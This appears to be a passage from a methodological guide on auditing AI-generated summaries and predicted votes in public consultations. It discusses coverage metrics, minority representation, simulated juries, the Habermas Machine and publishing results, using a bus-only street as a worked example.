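Mahajan classed participants as "excluded" if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average. This applied to 16.9% of them on education and 15.3% on trust. Figures like these are expected however good the summary is, because about 16% of any bell-shaped set of scores falls below that line. Moving the line to half a standard deviation below the average raises the education figure to 31.8%, and moving it to two lowers it to 1.6%.

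The differences between groups are more informative. Mahajan used k-means to sort the education answers into nine clusters and the trust answers into seven. In the clusters that criticised AI or doubted its oversight, between 33% and 88% of people fell below the coverage threshold, while in some clusters closer to official policy almost nobody did. The worst-covered were "Critique of EdTech", at 78.6%, and "Distrust in oversight", at 88.1%. The clusters ranked in the same order at every threshold Mahajan used. Their names came mainly from GPT-4o-mini, so they need the same caution as any other model-generated theme name.

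In the preprint, Mahajan reported that the official summaries did worse than chance. To estimate chance, the software drew six participants at random 2,000 times and treated each group's answers as a summary. The official summaries' average coverage was 9.1% lower than the random groups' average on education and 8.0% lower on trust.

The comparison was uneven because each random "sentence" was a participant's whole text, which could combine answers to three questions and so touch on several subjects. It was also written in the same everyday style as the answers it had to match.

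In a later abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, Mahajan reports that the official summaries had higher average coverage than random text of exactly the same length. Whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. The change in length probably explains much of the reversal, and the April result is no longer good evidence that the summaries did worse than chance.

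In the later abstract, low coverage is still concentrated among people who criticised educational technology or distrusted technology and its oversight. Mahajan also built alternative summaries from passages in some submissions and tested them on other submissions. At the same length as the official summaries, they scored higher both on average and for the worst-covered submissions. They had an advantage because they were built to score well on this measure, but the result suggests that lack of space wasn't the only reason for the gaps.

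**Explicit and inferred sentences.** The April preprint also classifies each summary sentence as explicit, if participants' texts directly support it, or inferred. On education, three of the six sentences were explicit. One of the inferred sentences, "Public infrastructure must ensure equitable access to these opportunities", had no close match among the answers. On trust, five were explicit.

The preprint gives two accounts of how sentences were labelled explicit or inferred. In one, the label depends on a cut-off of 0.55 for average similarity to the ten nearest texts. In the other, GPT-4o-mini decides. The labels don't follow the cut-off, since a sentence on trust with a similarity of 0.526 is labelled explicit, while another with 0.690 is labelled inferred. They are better read as a model's judgments, which a person should check.

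**Changes in stance.** GPT-4o-mini also compared the stance of each education sentence with the nearest answers. It rated one sentence as matching, four as softening or neutralising what people wrote, and one as reversing it. The supposed reversal looks more like another softening. The summary described critical thinking and other broad skills as "emphasized over narrow technical training", while the participants with the nearest answers wanted the humanities and critical thinking to replace AI-focused training.

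Repeated runs of the model disagreed too often for Mahajan to use the stance results for trust, with a kappa of 0.554 against a minimum of 0.60. The education labels passed at 0.764, which shows that the model tended to repeat its answers but not that a person would agree with them.

The model also examined three pairs of clusters with very different views on education. The summary included both sides in two pairs. In the third, it included people who wanted workforce skills but left out the critics of educational technology. A city could check by hand whether its summary includes both sides of the main disagreement in its own consultation.

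To measure concept recall, Mahajan extracted key phrases from the answers and summaries. About 77% of the education summary's phrases also appeared in the answers, but only 13.2% of the participants' phrases appeared in the summary. For the trust summary, the figures were 83% and 18.2%. Mahajan considers this imbalance inconsistent with good-faith compression.

That inference is too strong. Each topic had over 2,200 different phrases, and even a fair writer could not fit most of them into six sentences. A short summary can reuse people's words much more easily than it can include all of them. The method also matched word stems, so it could miss a point that the summary made in different words. Concept recall would be more useful for comparing two summaries of the same length, or how much each one keeps from supporters and opponents.

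### Why low similarity isn't proof of exclusion

A low coverage score can mean that a summary omitted someone's view or that it expressed the view differently. Mahajan gives the example of "AI will destroy the teaching profession" becoming "concerns about job displacement". The two may be only moderately similar, although the summary did include the person's view in a weakened form. A weakened view needs a different correction from an omitted one.

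In a larger example from the audit, 88.1% of the people in the "Distrust in oversight" cluster counted as excluded, even though the official trust summary had a sentence on strong scepticism and strict regulation. That sentence may have failed to convey what they meant, but someone has to read it beside their comments to find out.

Length and style can affect the score too. After adjusting for other features of the text, Mahajan estimated that coverage was about 0.04 lower for the shortest fifth of responses and about 0.02 higher for responses with assertive language. Mahajan interprets these differences as signs of who gets left out. Some of the effect could come from how coverage is measured, since a three-word comment may not resemble a formal policy sentence even when both make the same point.

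Who counts as excluded also depends on the embedding model. When Mahajan repeated the audit with two other models, 86% to 91% of participants kept the same status. The 9% to 14% whose status changed are a substantial share, because only about one in six participants was below the line to begin with. A city shouldn't rely on one score to tell a resident that the summary excluded them.

High similarity is no guarantee of inclusion either, since a comment can score well against a sentence that contradicts it.

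A better measure tests whether a reader could learn the person's opinion from the summary. *What Are They Talking About?* (2025) does this for discussions of news. Experts first break each discussion into "atomic opinions", each containing one point. The measure is then the share that a reader could infer from the summary:

coverage = opinions that can be inferred from the summary / all opinions

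This applies the backwards entailment test to every point people made, not only to their stance. It takes more computation than comparing embeddings, so a city could use embedding similarity to find comments that may be missing from the summary, then use entailment to check whether they are missing.

Overall coverage can be high even when coverage of one side is low. Suppose supporters of the closure make 150 points and opponents make 50, and the summary covers 135 and 25 of them. Total coverage is 80%, but it is 90% for supporters and only 50% for opponents. The city should calculate coverage separately for each side, and for any other group it has good reason to watch.

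### Minority views across 18 models

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tests more broadly whether models neglect unusual opinions, using a dataset called DeliberationBank. For the dataset, 300 people in the United States answered each of ten questions on technology, social media and public policy, giving 3,000 opinions. Five models then wrote 750 summaries.

Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated one of the summaries from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view and how informative, neutral and suitable for policymaking it was. They also compared it with a second summary. The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 models.

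The overall scores were close, from 0.550 to 0.622 on a scale of 0 to 1. They improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. A city with thousands of comments can't assume that giving a model all of them at once will produce a more representative summary.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They identified minorities in two ways:

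- They asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the country.
- They used software to find the 10% of opinions whose embeddings were most unusual within each stance or topic.

All the models represented self-described minorities less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For the opinions that software picked out, the average gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI, though a few models showed no gap. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result.

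The two methods found mostly different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. One participant who felt in the minority wrote that they weren't sure whether tariffs would help or harm, which is not a rare opinion. Another linked tariffs to conversations about race, an unusual argument, but didn't feel in the minority. A city that checks for only one kind of minority could easily miss the other.

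The consistency across models is persuasive evidence of a gap, but the gap's size is uncertain. DeliberationJudge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's ratings, although the next-best model reached about 0.20. The judge could also be worse at recognising unusual opinions than common ones when a summary includes them. It was trained on ratings from people who hadn't contributed to the summaries they rated, so it learned to judge whether a summary matched someone's view, not whether the model had dropped their comment. Newer models have replaced some of those tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, so a city should measure the gap in its own summary.

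A fair summary doesn't have to give every view equal space. If one resident in 200 wants a tram, half a sentence or a line in an appendix may be enough. The city should decide how to cover views held by few people before it sees the summary, for example by promising to list every distinct objection at least once. Without such a rule, the model determines which small groups are left out.

### What to publish beside a summary

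The Consultation Institute expects more people to ask whether an analysis kept minority perspectives or marginalised them. A city can answer with a short table published next to the summary. The figures here are invented:

| Check | Entry for the bus-only street |
|---|---|
| Who took part | 200 residents sent one comment each. Forty of them sent the same campaign letter. They chose to take part and may differ from other residents. |
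| What the votes measure | The city chose 100 of the 200 at random to vote on the closure, and 60 were in favour. |
| Accuracy of the themes | Two people labelled 50 random comments without seeing the software's themes. Their F1 was 0.78 with each other, and 0.74 and 0.72 with the software. |
| Corrected counts | The software found 30 comments about deliveries. After the check, the estimate is 36. |
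| Comments outside the themes | Nine comments fitted no theme. The appendix contains all nine, with names removed. |
| Coverage by stance | The first draft covered 90% of supporters' points and 50% of opponents'. The published version covers 88% and 86%. |
| Comments least like the summary | Staff read the 20 with the lowest similarity. Fourteen made points already in the summary, and six did not. Staff added four of those points. |
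| Points left out | The appendix lists every point missing from the summary, with the number of people who made it. |

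## Handling predicted votes and simulated participants

Some tools report predicted votes as well as actual ones because nobody can judge every statement in a large consultation. Gelauff studied 119 Polis conversations, and a typical one collected 128 statements but only about 32 votes per participant. A new statement has no votes, so software can rank it immediately only by predicting them.

The gaps in the vote table aren't random, because Polis shows some statements more often than others. Its priority formula includes the share of votes that agree, adjusted so that it is never zero and then squared. After ten votes, the adjusted share is 11/12 for a statement everyone agreed with and 1/12 for one everyone disagreed with, so the first gets 121 times the priority of the second if they are otherwise the same. Gelauff found that a bug switched this off between March 2025 and July 2026. When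 the formula works as intended, statements that people dislike tend to collect fewer votes, so software has to guess more of the votes on them.

### How software guesses a vote

One method relies on other people's votes. Polis simply enters the average, but software can also look for patterns, as Gelauff did to estimate how authors would have voted on their own statements. In simplified form, the method goes through the statements a person has already voted on and adds up:

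score = Σ (correlation of votes on that statement with votes on the new one) × (the person's vote)

Suppose a resident agreed with "Run more buses" (1) and disagreed with "Remove the parking bays" (−1). If votes on these statements correlate with votes on the closure at 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. This barely counts as agreement, but if the software stores only "agree", nobody can tell this guess from a near certainty. The method also needs many votes. Gelauff required at least ten shared voters for each pair of statements, and could score only about half of the statements participants had written.

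Remesh, another platform for collecting opinions, combines votes with embeddings to infer missing votes, according to Small and colleagues. A participant's vote on one statement can then inform a guess about how they would vote on a new statement with similar wording, even one that means the opposite.

A language model can use what a participant wrote to predict how that person would rate a new statement. Fish and colleagues call this a discriminative query. Their prompt contains the participant's answers to open questions, their ratings of other statements with reasons, and the new statement. The model then predicts a rating from 0 to 6. The software averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probability, so a 20% chance of 3, 50% of 4 and 30% of 5 gives 4.1.

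Most participants supply much less than this. Small and colleagues report that around 90% of people in Polis conversations only vote, and each resident in the bus-only street example sent one comment. When a model has little evidence about a person, its predictions may reflect its own leanings. Small and colleagues had Claude vote on the statements from Bowling Green as if it were a participant, and its votes were closer to those of the more progressive of the two opinion groups.

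Jigsaw's simulated juries rank statements by predictions like these. If one model plays every juror, the jurors can all make the same mistake, even though the word "jury" suggests independent judgements. One likely mistake is favouring bland statements. In a 2025 follow-up to their first paper, Fish and colleagues noticed that models tended to rate short, generic statements higher, so they added a separate score for how much of a person's detail a statement included. Without such a correction, "Residents want a pleasant street" could easily outrank a proposal with a delivery deadline.

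### AI representatives

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes and then joins discussions on the user's behalf. The agent writes an opinion for the user, can propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks the available statements. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements in pairs, picks the winner. The site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions when the paper was written.

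Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone had an average cosine similarity of 0.745. Those written after an interview on the topic were more varied, with an average of 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". This pattern is what one would expect if the model's usual answer were replacing the user's, and longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and varied opinions aren't necessarily accurate.

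Habermolt also fills gaps in agents' rankings. When someone adds a statement after an agent has ranked the others, Habermolt puts the new one in the middle of that agent's list. The new statement then ranks above everything in the bottom half and below everything in the top half, whatever the user thinks of it. Agents can move it later, but Low and colleagues found exactly one ranking for each agent in each discussion, which suggests that these placeholders usually stay where Habermolt put them.

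Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points them to an action that may have misrepresented them. Of the 91 users whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only 8 revised one. Some of the other 83 may have been happy with what their agent wrote, but others may never have read it. A correction also carries over only to what the agent writes in future, not to similar opinions it has already submitted elsewhere. A city that allowed AI representatives should therefore treat their rankings as predictions until residents confirm them.

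### The guarantee in generative social choice

Generative social choice uses predicted ratings to choose a small set of statements that represents everyone. Suppose the city wants five statements for its 200 residents, so that each statement represents 40 people. The process has three steps:

1. Find a statement and 40 residents for which the lowest rating among the 40 is as high as possible.
2. Add the statement to the set and remove those 40 residents from the pool.
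3. Repeat with the remaining residents until the set is complete.

A model writes the statements, and its predicted ratings determine which residents go with each one.

Fish and colleagues proved that this process satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. Let n be the number of people and k the number of statements. Write uᵢ(α) for person i's rating of a statement α, and ω(i) for the statement that the process assigns to that person. Each statement goes to an equal share of people, give or take rounding, and there is no group S, statement α and rating θ for which:

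|S| ≥ n/k, and for everyone in S, uᵢ(α) ≥ θ but uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ

Here α can be any statement that someone could write, not only one in the set. If a group of 40 residents would all rate some possible statement at least 5, then at least one of them would also rate their assigned statement at least 5. Under this guarantee, the other 39 could rate theirs below 5.

The proof assumes that the model predicts every rating perfectly and always finds the best possible statement. In the follow-up, Fish and colleagues relaxed both assumptions. If no predicted rating is wrong by more than β points, and the model's statements fall short of the best ones by at most δ points, a modified process can keep the guarantee with 2β + δ points of slack. For example, with β = 1 and δ = 0, if 40 residents would all rate the same statement 5, the guarantee is only that at least one of them has a statement they would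 rate 3 or higher. No process with the same errors can guarantee less slack. In simulations with modest errors in both predicting and writing, the original guarantee failed in 45 of 100 cases, compared with none when both were perfect.

### What the trials tested

In November 2023, Fish and colleagues used the process to study how far chatbots should personalise their answers. They surveyed 100 US residents and had GPT-4 help turn the answers into five statements. A second group of 100 then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each one to maximise the total rating. In this second group, 75 people said their statement captured their view "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly".

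Real people gave these ratings, so they are far better evidence than a simulated jury's score. They show that the five statements were good, but they don't show that the model's predictions about individuals were right, because it had predicted ratings for the first group, who never saw the finished statements. The measure is also generous, because each person in the second group ended up with their favourite of the five, or one they liked just as much. Four of the five were about privacy or control over personal data, so the set covered a popular concern several times and left little room for others.

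A later version of the paper replaces this trial with one on abortion, a harder subject for finding agreement. In the new trial, 84 of 100 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This version also tests individual predictions. Participants had rated five example statements, and the researchers hid one rating at a time and had GPT-4o predict it, for 500 predictions in all. The predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. It did almost as well (83.3%) when both ratings were of the same statement, so it could tell people apart and wasn't just recognising popular statements.

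These results are good, but they don't quantify the guarantee. The β in the formula is the largest error, not the average, and some of the 500 predictions will have been off by more than 0.93. The participants had also written far more about themselves than people usually do in a consultation.

The follow-up includes a test closer to ordinary public input. It used what 51 Polis users from Bowling Green had written to predict their support for other people's statements. Each user had voted for at least five such statements and against at least five. For 84% of users, the average predicted score was higher for five statements they had voted for than for five they had voted against. This is easier than predicting a single vote, because an average of five can hide several mistakes. A second way of prompting the model also scored 84%, but the gap between a user's liked and disliked statements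 under one method barely correlated with the gap under the other (0.13). The size of a predicted score is therefore poor evidence of how strongly someone feels. The follow-up also compared whole sets of statements, but a model rated them, so those ratings are themselves predictions.

Predicted votes may be more useful for estimating totals than individual choices, provided they supplement real votes. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used data from volunteers who had chosen between pairs of policies during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the two main candidates' programmes. Models trained on some of the choices predicted the rest better than a rule that assumed everyone backs whatever their own side proposes. Adding predictions to a random sample of the volunteers gave a more accurate estimate of the whole group's preferences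 than the sample alone.

### How an accurate model can reverse a majority

Suppose the city wants to know whether residents would accept a six-month trial of the closure, and 45% of them would. A model correctly identifies 90% of supporters and 70% of opponents, so it mistakes the other 30% of opponents for supporters. Its estimate of support is:

0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.57

The model correctly predicts the views of 79% of residents (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.7), but it reports 57% support when actual support is 45%. In every 100 residents, it wrongly counts about 16 opponents as supporters and only about 4 supporters as opponents, so the errors don't cancel out. A simulated jury of 10,000 with the same error rates would also report 57%, with a smaller margin of error.

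In general, if p is the true share of supporters, s the share of supporters the model identifies correctly and t the share of opponents it identifies correctly:

predicted = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − t)

Anyone who knows s and t can run this backwards:

p = (predicted − (1 − t)) / (s + t − 1)

The city can estimate s and t by hiding real votes from the model and asking it to predict them. The city has 100 votes on the closure, 60 for and 40 against. If the model gets 54 of the 60 and 28 of the 40 right, s is 0.9 and t is 0.7. The corrected estimate for the trial is (0.57 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 45%.

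The accuracy of this correction depends on the hidden votes used to test the model. With 40 opponents to test on, the 95% margin of error on t is about 14 percentage points. Across that range, the corrected support for the trial runs from 28% to 55%, so the city still can't say whether most residents are in favour. The model may also make different mistakes about a trial than about a permanent closure. If s + t is close to 1, the model's predictions are little better than guessing and no correction will help.

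Asking 100 randomly chosen residents to vote on the trial would give a margin of error of about 7 points without any model. The city should ask residents directly when the question matters and a survey costs little.

The error rates also need breaking down by group. Here is one way that the same 100 hidden votes could divide:

| Group | Supporters identified | Opponents identified |
|---|---|---|
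| Regular bus users | 38 of 40 (95%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Other residents | 16 of 20 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Everyone | 54 of 60 (90%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

The model seems to treat bus use as a sign of support for the closure, and it wrongly predicts support from most bus users who oppose it. If 45% of each group supported some other plan and the error rates stayed the same, the model would report support of 76% among bus users and 47% among everyone else. A councillor would see a large divide between two groups with the same level of support. Ten opponents are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but enough to justify collecting more votes before comparing the groups.

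### Simulated groups that agree too easily

Some tools make simulated participants talk to each other before reaching a decision, which adds another possible source of error. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), Shao used language models to replay 100 real group discussions of the Wason task, a puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao created one agent for each person and gave it that person's answer from before the discussion. A single DeepSeek model played all the agents, once in chat mode and once in a reasoning mode, and the same code scored the people and the agents.

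The human groups reached full agreement 24% of the time if everyone's last recorded answer counts, and 57% of the time if people who never posted a message are excluded. The fairest comparison with the simulated groups uses the 45 human groups in which everyone posted. All members gave the same final answer in 51.1% of these groups, against 85.2% of the simulated groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. The 95% interval for the gap is 19 to 49 percentage points in chat mode and 30 to 59 in reasoning mode.

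Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, which is normally a reason for caution, but the gaps were even larger in the comparison planned in advance, which covered all 100 groups. A comparison based on the answers people actually submitted gave almost the same gaps as the 45 groups.

Agreement wasn't a sign of accuracy, either. When Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "candle", 98.7% of the groups in reasoning mode still agreed, and 74% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer. When the agents couldn't see each other's messages, agreement fell from 87% to 31% in chat mode, but only from 100% to 91% in reasoning mode. Apparently the chat agents were following one another, while the reasoning agents mostly reached the same answer on their own.

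Whether to close a street is a question with no correct answer, so these gaps may not apply to it. Shao also reports that agents agreed too little on a subjective task. A city therefore can't correct a simulated consensus by subtracting 34 points, because it doesn't know whether the simulation overstates or understates agreement.

Silent participants matter for ordinary predictions too. About a fifth of the people in Shao's groups never posted, but almost every agent posted. Similarly, a tool that predicts "agree" or "disagree" for every resident assigns opinions to people who have none. In Gelauff's data, one participant in ten passed on at least 47% of the statements they responded to in their first session. Models should be able to predict "pass", and the test on hidden votes should include it.

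### Reporting predictions

A predicted vote is an interpolated position, even if the prediction turns out to be right. It should have its own column and never go into a total with votes that people cast. For the bus-only street, the city could publish:

| Statement | Votes cast | Predictions for residents who didn't vote | Estimate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street to everything except buses | 60 agree, 40 disagree | 66 of 100 agree | About 60 of 100 agree |
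| Try the closure for six months | None | 114 of 200 agree | About 90 of 200 agree, but anywhere from 57 to 111 is plausible |

The city should publish the error rate for each group next to this table, along with the number of hidden votes used to calculate it. A single accuracy figure isn't enough, because the predictions here were 79% accurate and still reversed a majority. The city should also name the model and describe what information it had about each person, because a prediction based on a long interview deserves more trust than one based on a single comment.

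The wording matters as much as the columns, because "participants agreed", "residents support" and "the public backs" all describe something people did or thought. For a prediction, the city should write "a model estimated that 114 of 200 residents would agree" and add that nobody has voted. It should not write "simulated participants agreed", because a reader in a hurry will skip the word "simulated".

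When a resident later votes, the real vote should replace the prediction in the published table. The old prediction should stay in the record as another test of the model.

### Predicting in order to ask

Prediction is best used to help a city decide which questions to put to people. If a model drafts 300 possible compromises and residents have the patience to vote on only ten, the city can use predicted ratings to make a shortlist. The predictions only have to put the statements in roughly the right order, as GPT-4o did in the abortion survey. A mistake at this stage would waste a question, which is less serious than misrepresenting residents in a published result.

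Predictions can also show whose vote would be most informative. If a model gives a resident a probability q of agreeing, the uncertainty about that vote is q(1 − q). This is 0.25 when q is 50%, but less than 0.05 when q is 95%. The city therefore learns about five times as much from asking a resident at 50% as from asking one at 95%, provided the probabilities are realistic.

Small and colleagues suggest a similar use in Polis, where predictions could help choose the next statement each person sees. They also propose using predictions to check a summary. A good summary should let readers predict how people voted, so it may fail to represent participants whose votes are hard to predict from it. Polis could also show people how well the model captures their position, though Small and colleagues warn that an overconfident model might lead them to leave early.

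A shortlist can still exclude people without anyone noticing, because residents never get to vote on a statement that the model wrongly predicts they will dislike. The city should reserve two or three of the ten places for statements chosen at random, and let residents add their own statements. If the random statements regularly do better than the model predicted, the city should stop using the model to choose the others.

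## Putting machine-written common ground to a vote

Support for a shortlist that a model predicted residents would like is only an estimate until they vote on it. Researchers have held such votes with groups of five, with panels of a thousand people and with peacebuilders during a war. In some of these projects, the organisers later published wording that nobody had voted on.

### The Habermas Machine, step by step

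Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. A group, usually of five, takes a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and then:

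1. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion in private, in 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, and the Schulze method picks a winner from the predictions. The software repeats this and the previous step to get several winners.
4. Participants read those statements, rate how strongly they agree with each, and rank them. The Schulze method picks a winner from the real rankings.
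5. Each person privately writes a critique of that winner.
6. The system drafts revised statements using the critiques, and participants rate and rank those too.
7. Participants choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes. Participants never speak to each other, and they knew that an algorithm had written the statements.

The software applies the same voting rule twice, first to predicted rankings of the draft statements and then to participants' actual rankings. If a city stopped after the first round, no one would have voted on its statement. Participants never see the drafts that a predicted shortlist leaves out, so the city should keep those drafts for an auditor, who can look for one that residents might have preferred.

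### What the experiments found

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. In every round, participants saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine. They preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

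They also agreed more strongly with the machine's statements. These were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but the difference in agreement remained after the researchers adjusted for length. The test left out the critiques, so it compared the machine's first drafts with those of mediators who were briefly trained volunteers, not professionals.

Another 155 people from outside the groups judged the statements on nine qualities. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Their ratings showed no statistically significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarising. Fair summary and minority inclusion are the closest of these measures to faithfulness and coverage, so Tessler and colleagues'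 56% shouldn't be used as evidence that a machine reports people's views more accurately.

The evidence that critiques help is stronger. Across three sets of groups totaling 1,692 participants, people chose the revised statement over the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it because it came later and they had worked on it. Tessler and colleagues therefore had another 245 people, in 50 groups, write critiques and then compare statements generated with and without those critiques. People still preferred the statements that used the critiques, even after the researchers adjusted for length. A city that puts a draft to a vote should ask for comments on it first.

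The critiques seem to have especially helped people who held the minority opinion. The researchers used embeddings to place opinions and statements on a line from disagreement to agreement. People in the minority made up 29% of participants on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. This measure is rough, since the position of a person's text on the line correlated at only 0.64 with the stance they reported.

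Participants' views also changed during the process. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In a separate experiment, agreement didn't rise when people read each other's opinions without a mediator. When asked what best expressed their current view, participants chose the final group statement in about two thirds of rounds and their own original opinion in the other third.

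This is encouraging for anyone who wants agreement, although philosophers dispute whether agreement is the right goal. It also means that a final vote records what people think after taking part. The vote can't show that the statement accurately summarised their original comments, so the city should check that separately.

### Turning points of consensus into policy

Larger groups need a different process. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), Konya, Schirch and colleagues wrote guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. For each topic, a panel of 200 to 300 Americans answered open questions on Remesh and voted on each other's answers. Software estimated the missing votes and ranked each answer by the level of agreement in the demographic group that agreed with it least.

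GPT-4 turned the top answers into policy clauses, typically 30 to 40, and the organisers chose 7 to 15. Experts suggested changes, a second panel gave feedback, and about 1,000 people voted on each clause and on the guidelines as a whole. Support for the guidelines as a whole was 75% for medical advice, 78% for vaccines and 81% for wars and conflicts. It was at least 70% in every demographic group the researchers measured. Support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95%. Each topic took about two weeks and cost around $10,000.

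Participants voted on the finished text, so the results are much better evidence than the predicted support used earlier in the process. But these participants had read background material and arguments for and against the guidelines. Their support also rose after they considered the clauses one by one, so people who saw only a headline might vote differently.

The votes don't show where the clauses came from. To help the organisers choose, software paired each clause with the participant's answer that best supported it and calculated:

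justification = entailment × agreement

GPT-4 judged entailment from 0 to 1, and agreement was the answer's estimated support in the group that favoured it least. In one example, an entailment of 0.8 and agreement of 0.6 gave a justification of 0.48. The participant had written that an assistant should favour reputable medical sources if a user clearly intended to make a health decision. The clause dropped that condition and added that the assistant should provide links and peer-reviewed studies. An entailment score of 0.8 is generous given these changes, and a careful labeller wouldn't call the clause a paraphrase.

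Other content came from experts. After doctors commented on a draft, the organisers added a clause that ranks medical sources, with medical society guidelines at the top and doctors' opinions at the bottom. The public could vote on this clause, but it would be wrong to report that the public proposed it.

### Edits made after the vote

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) describes the opposite order, in which the public voted before the organisers wrote the final text. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to use Polis to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept those with enough support in both opinion groups, removed duplicates, combined similar ideas and reworded the results as principles for training a model.

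They made one principle from three statements: one against racist or sexist remarks by an AI, one that "AI should not encourage racism", and one against discrimination by race or sexual preference. Under the principle, the model should prefer whichever response "least encourages racism or sexism" and is itself the least racist, sexist or discriminatory. None of the three statements mentions encouraging sexism. The principle also replaces a ban with a comparison, so the model could prefer a racist response if the other one were more racist. Most participants would probably accept these changes, but they voted on the original statements, and Anthropic describes no later vote on the principles. In the labels used for the bus-only street, the statements are "quoted, voted on" and the principle is "merged, none".

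People did this editing, but a model asked to tidy up a list of approved statements could easily make the same changes. Anthropic considered putting each statement unchanged into a template that told the model to choose the response most consistent with it, but decided against this because the principles it knew to work were written in a different style. A city doesn't need to match that style, so it can publish the approved sentence as it stands and put any explanation outside the quotation marks.

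*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent project that made similar edits to a text with much higher stakes. The team worked with more than 100 peacebuilders between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, and treated Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza as three groups. GPT-4 models condensed participants' most widely supported answers into collective statements. Language experts and representatives of all sides reviewed the statements before participants voted, and no software filled in missing votes at this stage.

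Five demands to world leaders had at least 90% agreement in every group, and five messages to people in the region had at least 84%. The participants were self-selected peacebuilders, so the results are weak evidence about Israelis and Palestinians in general.

The organisers then put the five demands into a joint letter, and Konya and colleagues report no vote on the letter itself. The letter widened one demand, from including civil society "in peacebuilding discussions" to including it in "all peacebuilding and diplomatic discussions". A government could accept the first and refuse the second. The letter also has an introduction and a closing appeal that weren't among the demands.

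Translation caused a smaller problem. In English, one demand was for a fund to lay the foundations of a "comprehensive solution". The solution was long-term in the Hebrew version, and both comprehensive and long-term in the Arabic. People who agreed with this demand in different languages had therefore read slightly different versions of it.

### How many people support both halves?

High support for separate points doesn't show how many people support all of them. In the bus-only street example, the votes suggest that 60% of residents support the closure and 55% support morning deliveries. We call these shares a and b, and we use x for the share who support both.

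Everyone in x supports the closure and supports deliveries, so x can't be larger than either a or b. The share who support at least one of the two is a + b − x, because adding a and b counts the people who support both twice. That share can't be more than 1, so x must be at least a + b − 1. It can't be negative either, which gives:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ x ≤ min(a, b)

For the street, this gives the earlier range of 15% to 55%. The overlap would be 33% (0.6 × 0.55) only if residents' views on the closure were unrelated to their views on deliveries. People who want the vans gone might well support the closure and oppose deliveries, which would make the overlap smaller.

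Sampling error widens the range. If both shares are at the bottom of their margins of error (53% and 48%), the overlap could be as small as 1%, and if both are at the top (67% and 62%), it could be as large as 62%. The city could have avoided most of this uncertainty by asking the same 100 residents both questions and counting how many said yes to both.

When people vote on n points separately, the lowest possible share who support them all is the sum of the shares supporting each point minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. The peacebuilders' five demands had at least 92%, 90%, 93%, 94% and 93% agreement in each group. These add up to 4.62, and subtracting 4 leaves 0.62, so at least 62% of every group agreed with all five. That is reassuring but well below the 90% a reader of the letter might assume. With ten points at 90% each, the minimum would be zero. Konya and colleagues' policy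 guidelines avoid this problem because people also voted on each set of guidelines as a whole.

### Why supporting both isn't accepting the bargain

Even an exact count of people who support both halves wouldn't show how many accept "a bus-only street provided morning deliveries are allowed". The following invented figures match the city's two votes:

| View | Residents per 100 | Closure | Deliveries | Bargain |
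|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want the street free of vans as well as cars | 35 | Yes | No | No |
| Want both | 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oppose the closure, but could live with it if vans can deliver | 30 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Oppose both | 10 | No | No | No |

Only 25% support both halves, but 55% accept the bargain, because 30 people who would vote against the closure alone accept it as part of the bargain. If those 30 refused the bargain, support would fall to 25%. If they accepted and the 35 who dislike vans also decided the bargain was better than nothing, support would rise to 90%. Separate votes on the two halves would be 60% and 55% in every case.

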